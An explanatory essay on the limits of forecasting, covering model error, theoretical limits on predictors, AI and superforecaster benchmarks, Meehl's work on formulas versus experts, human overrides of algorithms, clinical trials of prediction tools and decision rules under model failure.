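More precise measurement doesn't correct a model whose equations are slightly wrong. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith argue that such errors can ruin even probabilistic forecasts. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the demon as an intelligence that could calculate the entire future from the laws of nature and the exact present. One apprentice has the right equations but is unsure of the starting state, while another has the same uncertainty and also uses slightly wrong equations.

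The example is a population of fish, written as a fraction *x* of its maximum. In the model, the next value is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The true rule gives a next value that differs from the model's by at most about 0.005. If one apprentice uses the model, the other uses the true rule, and both start with the same range of possible values, their probabilities agree for a few steps and then become very different. An apprentice who offered bets at the model's odds would probably go broke.

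Suppose any error doubles at each step and the starting value is known to within a range 0.001 wide. After six steps, the forecast range is 0.064 wide. If the model is also wrong by 0.002 in the same direction at every step, those errors accumulate to 0.002 × (2⁶ − 1), or 0.126. The true value is then outside the forecast range, so the forecast assigned it zero probability. A better starting measurement would narrow the range without moving it closer to the true value.

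Erica Thompson, a researcher who worked with Smith, named the problem the "hawkmoth effect". In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), Goodwin and Winsberg dispute that the fish example reveals much about climate projections. Those projections concern long-run averages, which can be similar under two rules that give different results at each step. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg argue that nobody has shown this sensitivity to be widespread among nonlinear models. Frigg and Smith replied in *An Ineffective Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2022) that they claim only that if a model is unstable in this way, errors in its structure limit the probabilities it can usefully provide.

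The conditional claim is sound, and the fish example shows that the problem can occur. Forecasters can check whether it occurs in a particular system by comparing probabilities with outcomes. Weather services do this every day and can correct many of the errors they find. The argument is stronger for detailed forecasts of conditions decades ahead, because the outcomes will be known too late to correct the model.

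Adjusting a model until its forecasts fit doesn't show whether the equations or the starting measurements caused the error. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, improved GraphCast's forecasts about equally by adjusting its starting states or its internal parameters. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. A system with several independent models can therefore separate the two kinds of error better than a system with one, unless the models share an error.

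### Limits for every predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. Given any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, a second program can run it at each step and output the opposite of its prediction. The first program gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, even though the sequence follows a definite rule.

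Suppose a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each digit of the sequence is chosen to be the opposite of its prediction. The program first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. That makes a tie, and the cycle repeats. The program is wrong every time, even though the sequence follows the simple pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better program would predict this pattern but would fail on another sequence chosen the same way to contradict its own predictions. Giving probabilities doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with a digit to which the program gave 50% or less. The program's Brier score is then at least 0.25, no better than always answering 50%.

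Putnam's sequence can be written down in advance, whereas the contrary partygoer reacts to each announcement. A different program could predict the sequence perfectly. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would eventually predict any sequence a computer can generate, but Putnam's argument implies that no computer can run the predictor.

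David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem is about a learner's average accuracy across all possible worlds. Suppose four patients will each either recover or not, which makes 16 possible worlds. A learner is given the outcomes for two patients and predicts the other two. Those two still have four possible combinations of outcomes, and any prediction is right for one of the two patients on average. If all 16 worlds are equally likely, every learner therefore averages 50% on the patients whose outcomes it wasn't given, even one that predicts the opposite of what its data suggest. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result in 1997 for programs that search for the best option.

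The standard reply is that the world has simple patterns and isn't designed to defeat any particular learner. The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, and almost all of them have no pattern to learn. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 strings of 100 binary digits can be produced by a program of 80 digits or fewer. Planets, tides and diseases follow much simpler rules than that, so learners that favour simple rules do well. A program that can learn every pattern up to some level of complexity will fail only on sequences more complex than that, and there is no reason to expect nature to produce the one sequence that defeats a particular program.

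This reply is good for planets and tides but weaker where somebody gains from a system's mistakes. Researchers trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo, which is close to what Putnam described, and found an attack that worked 97% of the time.

### AI systems and superforecasters

Political and economic events are a harder test of general forecasting ability because they involve both chance and people who respond to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at giving probabilities for such events. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous. The research group Epoch AI notes that the systems can't have seen the answers in training, because the events have not yet happened.

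In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By October, according to Harford, the best specialised systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't. Nobody knows how much of the gap between the top scores and 100 is due to chance.

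The institute cautioned that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It added that the results may change as more events are decided, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

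Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast* a week after the July announcement. *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is weak evidence, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.006.

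Good Judgment also asked whether AI systems merely copy prediction markets. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from forecasting platforms, and the systems see a price or crowd forecast from ten days before their predictions are due. The superforecasters saw one too. In August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score on these questions by repeating that price unchanged:

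| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| The best AI system, from Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus considers it fair to judge these two without the correction because others had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the table. Its selection and its test therefore relied on many of the same results, which could make the system look better than it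 is (the optimizer's curse).

A competition run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Whatever the faults of ForecastBench, these results make it hard to dispute that AI systems and top human forecasters are roughly equal on questions about the near future.

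### What people would ask of a stronger system

There is good reason to expect more progress. A stronger system can detect a missing variable, find data on it, and consider hypotheses that no person has had time to examine. It can also design experiments to separate causes from correlations. The theorems by Richens and colleagues imply that an agent which succeeds at enough varied, long-term goals must have learned a good deal about how its environment works. Greater skill can also extend a forecast's range. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI weather systems have already outperformed physics-based ones on some records beyond their training data.

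But parity in predicting what will happen doesn't establish parity in predicting the effects of an action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Even a correct answer might not show the election's effect, since a weak economy could cause both the victory and the crash.

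An AI system could deal with part of this problem by forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, which would be far too much work for people. This would not help with variables it had failed to consider. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results. They can't do this with a real economy, and a more capable system would still have to wait 20 years to learn whether its 20-year forecasts were right.

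Skilled forecasters also have trouble when the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous math problems, during the year, and AI solved one. A single miss like this could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters relied too heavily on earlier rates of progress.

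People may also respond to a better system by giving it harder decisions, which can raise its overall error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes mistakes in 2% of familiar decisions and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and people use it only for the familiar ones. It then makes 2 mistakes per 100 decisions. A new system halves both rates, so people trust it with equal numbers of each kind. It makes 5.5 mistakes per 100 because half of its decisions are now unfamiliar.

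That may still be an improvement. If people got 15% of the unfamiliar decisions wrong, they and the old system would together have made 8.5 mistakes on the same 100 decisions. The comparison depends on the new system's 10% error rate on unfamiliar decisions, which is the hardest figure to measure in advance because there are few past cases to test it on.

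## When should people act on an accurate prediction, and when override it?

Someone who receives a forecast may know something about the case that the model leaves out. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on this habit gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg puts the chance close to zero.

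She is right to override the formula, because it doesn't account for the broken leg, and the leg's effect is obvious. But Meehl didn't think experts should override formulas often. According to Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice unusual facts, but wanted to check their guesses against outcomes, as one would check a formula's. Meehl devoted a later article, *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* (1958), to the problem.

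### Formulas and experts

Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one is about what counts, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Nearly all the studies were about reoffending, recovery from serious mental illness, or success in education or training.

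In one study, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting their school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors had both of those numbers, more test results, an eight-page form each student had filled in, and an interview, but their predictions were no better than the clerk's.

Larger reviews have given similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote that experts were more accurate in at most 5% of the review's 136 studies. Recht also cites a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 10% favoured the expert and the rest showed little difference.

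Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition when they have the same data as the experts and both are judged by their average score. For people with identical records, the best forecast is the share of them who will have the outcome. If the future resembles the past, a formula can calculate that share, and an expert can at best match it. This convincingly explains contests with equal data. But the Minnesota counsellors had far more data than the clerk and still didn't predict better, so extra information is not enough by itself for experts to win.

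### Corrections that made forecasts worse

People usually see the model's forecast and then decide whether to change it. Meehl describes an early study in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When the counsellors knew a formula's prediction, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the result was of borderline statistical significance.

When companies forecast demand for their products, a computer typically produces the first forecast and planners then adjust it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) reports on more than 60,000 such forecasts at four companies, where planners adjusted 75% of them. Small adjustments did not materially improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, while large ones tended to help. A plausible reason is that planners made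 large changes when they had definite information and small ones when the number merely looked wrong to them.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, a car parts retailer tested how its merchants' changes to a data-driven tool's recommendations affected profits. Overall, the changes reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. New products have short sales records, so the merchants may have known things about them that weren't in the tool's data.

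The effect of overrides is harder to measure in bail decisions. A lenient American judge releases more defendants before trial, so more of them will miss court or be arrested again, however well the judge predicts behaviour. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge's results in a large city with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but cases reached the judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from the records of judges who released more people.

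Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, the study covered only 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

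Both groups of judges used the recorded facts similarly but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money problems, which the algorithm leaves out, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that vivid event gave them very little information about the next defendant.

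### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

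Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The setup was the same for both, and the AI system was equally accurate on each:

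| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied.

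The results have changed little with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

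The comparison with the better performer is also slightly unfair to the combinations. Experimenters use the same results to pick the better performer and to set the standard, so the standard is a little too high on average (the optimizer's curse). This bias can't explain a case like the hotel reviews, where the AI was 18 percentage points ahead of the people.

Having a person check the AI's output is not a reliable safeguard. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Dividing the work may be better than having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have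 been the cause.

### What an override has to add

An override pays only if the person has information that the model lacks and judges its weight well. Suppose a share *q* of the patients with identical records recover, and the model gives each of them a probability of *q*. Its Brier score for this group is *q*(1 − *q*). A doctor changes the forecasts for individual patients, but her forecasts *p* still average *q*. With *y* for the outcome, her Brier score is

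*q*(1 − *q*) + Var(*p*) − 2 Cov(*p*, *y*)

The covariance measures how well her changes track who recovers, so it is zero if she has no useful information. The variance measures how much she changes the forecasts, and it counts against her whether or not she is right. With invented figures, suppose half of the patients recover and the doctor divides them into two equal groups, one of which she expects to do better:

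| Forecasts for the two groups | Actual recovery | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% (the model) | 50% overall | 0.25 |
| 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 0.34 |
| 80%, 20% | 60%, 40% | 0.28 |
| 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 0.24 |

In the third row, the doctor has real information about who will recover but gives it too much weight, so she does worse than the model. The less successful judges may have made this mistake when they relied on facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

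The broken leg is an easy case because giving it almost any reasonable weight would improve the forecast. Changing 90% to zero improves the expected Brier score as long as the true chance is below 45%. But the observer also has to recognise which other facts are as decisive as a broken leg. If she makes the same change every time the professor looks tired, and he goes to the cinema on 90% of those evenings too, each mistaken override worsens the expected score as much as a correct one improves it, so she would have to be right more than half the time to improve the forecasts overall.

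People who override a prediction can also count the same fact twice. If a model already accounts for age correctly, a doctor who raises a patient's predicted risk because the patient is 80 makes the prediction worse. The doctors who distrusted the low predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma had a better reason, because the model didn't account for the intensive care those patients received.

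An organisation can find out whether its overrides help by recording the model's forecast, the changed forecast and the reason for the change. If a correct override gains as much as a mistaken one loses, someone who is right in 60 of 100 overrides is two standard deviations above the 50 needed to break even. The records may show that only some people's overrides help, or that overrides help only for new products. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone. Such records are harder to keep for decisions such as bail, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done.

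### Testing the decision as well as the forecast

Recording overrides shows whether they improve the forecasts, but not whether using the model improves people's lives. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that accuracy scores give little assurance that it does, because they don't capture how people respond to the model. Doctors may ignore its alerts or act on them too late. Harm to patients can even go unnoticed because the AUC is rising.

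The most direct test is a randomised trial that compares outcomes with and without the model. Hospitals can randomise individual patients, but doctors who see alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently. A cluster-randomised trial avoids much of this problem by randomising whole wards or hospitals instead.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the model, and groups of wards adopt it in random order until all have it. Researchers compare wards that have the model with wards still waiting for it in the same months. If care is improving everywhere for other reasons, as it probably was in the EuroSCORE example, they don't mistake that improvement for an effect of the model. This design suits hospitals that want the model everywhere but can't introduce it all at once. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*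 (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a trial of this kind in several hospitals.

Hospitals have already completed some trials of sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one hospital. For 285 of them, the hospital used an automatic warning in the health record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The other 313 received standard care.

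| | Standard care | With the warning and message |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |

This is much better evidence of benefit than an AUC, because it measures what happened to patients. But the trial tested the warning and the message together, so it can't show how much the prediction contributed. The figures also cover only patients with sepsis and leave out the burden of false alarms on everyone else.

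A model's AUC is a poor guide to the size of its benefit, as a trial in Thailand shows. Alerts from a model with an excellent AUC of 0.93 raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital was already quick, so even a very good forecast could not speed up treatment much.

Trials have to be large to detect an effect on deaths. If using a model cut the death rate from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it randomised wards rather than individual patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. This is one reason to measure something that changes sooner, such as the time to antibiotics, although faster treatment does not always save lives.

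A trial can also test the policy on overrides. The car-parts retailer did this by studying how its merchants' discretion affected profits. A hospital could require doctors on some wards to give a reason before overriding a recommendation, and compare the results with those from wards without that rule.

### Conformal prediction

A trial takes months or years, and people have to make decisions in the meantime. It helps them to know how far the model's forecasts usually miss. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin of error with a guarantee. To get a 90% margin for a forecast of, say, a patient's length of stay, developers can proceed as follows:

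1. They set aside *n* past cases that they did not use to fit the model.
2. They measure the model's error on each of these cases, ignoring whether it was too high or too low, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. They report each new forecast plus or minus that amount.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 90 places is therefore 90%. In general, for a chosen miss rate α,

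P(outcome falls within the margin) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly misspecified. A poor model gets a wide margin, which is a useful warning.

But the guarantee is an average over all cases. If a tenth of cases are unusual, a 90% margin could contain the outcome for 95% of common cases but only 45% of unusual ones. Developers can calculate separate margins for groups they have thought of, such as children, if they have enough past cases from each.

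The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. The earlier model predicts an outcome from a proxy whose correlation with the true cause is 0.95. If the proxy and the cause both follow a bell curve, the model's 90% margin is about ±0.51. If the correlation drops to 0.8, the same margin contains the outcome only 59% of the time, and at zero correlation only 29%. Some versions of the method widen the margin after a run of misses. This restores the promised rate over the long run, but people will already have relied on the forecasts that missed.

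### Letting the system decline

When a forecast is too uncertain to act on, the system can pass the case to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100. A person charges $5 to review a case and gets 10% of the difficult ones wrong, so handing over a difficult case costs $5 plus an average of $10 in errors. The system should hand over every such case on which its chance of error is above 15%.

Passing uncertain cases to a person works only if the system's probabilities are well calibrated and the person does well on the cases they receive. Those cases tend to be the hardest, so a person's average error rate over all cases is a poor guide to how they will do. This approach also fails when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. The pneumonia models, for example, would have kept their low-risk forecasts for asthma patients and passed on other cases instead.

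A system that abstains can lower its error rate by answering only the easy questions, so anyone judging it needs to know how often it abstains. Meehl ran into this problem with a study from the 1920s that compared a formula with two prison psychiatrists. The formula predicted whether each of 1,000 prisoners would break parole, but the psychiatrists could class a man as doubtful. The published results did not include the number of doubtful cases, which made a fair comparison impossible.

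### Choosing an option that survives a model's failure

People can also hedge by choosing an action that works tolerably well even if the model is wrong. Suppose a farmer has a rainfall model that predicts a wet season. She can plant a crop that needs a lot of water or a hardier one. The following figures are invented:

| | Profit if the model is right | Profit if the model fails | Average with a 5% chance of failure |
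|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty crop | $100,000 | −$200,000 | $85,000 |
| Hardy crop | $90,000 | $60,000 | $88,500 |

The thirsty crop is the better choice according to the model's prediction, but the hardy crop is better once the farmer includes a 5% chance that the model will fail. The calculation weights the two possibilities as the formula for flawed risk estimates does. Choosing the hardy crop costs her $10,000 in a season when the model is right and saves her $260,000 when it fails. Over 100 seasons with five failures, she would give up $950,000 and save $1.3 million.

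She only needs to judge whether the chance of failure is above or below about 3.7%, because the two crops are equally good when it is 10,000 / (10,000 + 260,000). If the model has failed in 3 of the past 40 seasons, or 7.5%, the hardy crop looks better, though the estimate is very uncertain with so few failures.

Someone who can't put any probability on failure could choose the option with the best worst case, but this rule can be too cautious. Suppose the farmer could also rent out her land for $61,000 whatever the weather. Under this rule she would rent, earning $29,000 less than the hardy crop would bring in a wet season to gain $1,000 in a dry one. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned in the same conditions. The largest regret is $261,000 for the thirsty crop, $39,000 for renting and $10,000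 for the hardy crop, so under this rule she would plant the hardy crop.

The same comparison works with several models. If three rainfall models give different forecasts, the farmer can calculate each option's profit under all three and avoid any option that does terribly under one of them. All three models may leave out the same cause of drought, but the hardy crop would survive the drought anyway. It would not protect her against a new pest that attacked only hardy crops.

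Choosing the hardy crop costs little in this example because the two crops earn nearly the same when the model is right. If the thirsty crop earned $150,000 in a wet season, choosing the hardy one would cost $60,000 whenever the model was right, and the break-even chance of failure would rise to about 19%. If the model failed in only one season in 20, she would do better to follow its forecast, as long as she could afford to lose $200,000 when it failed.
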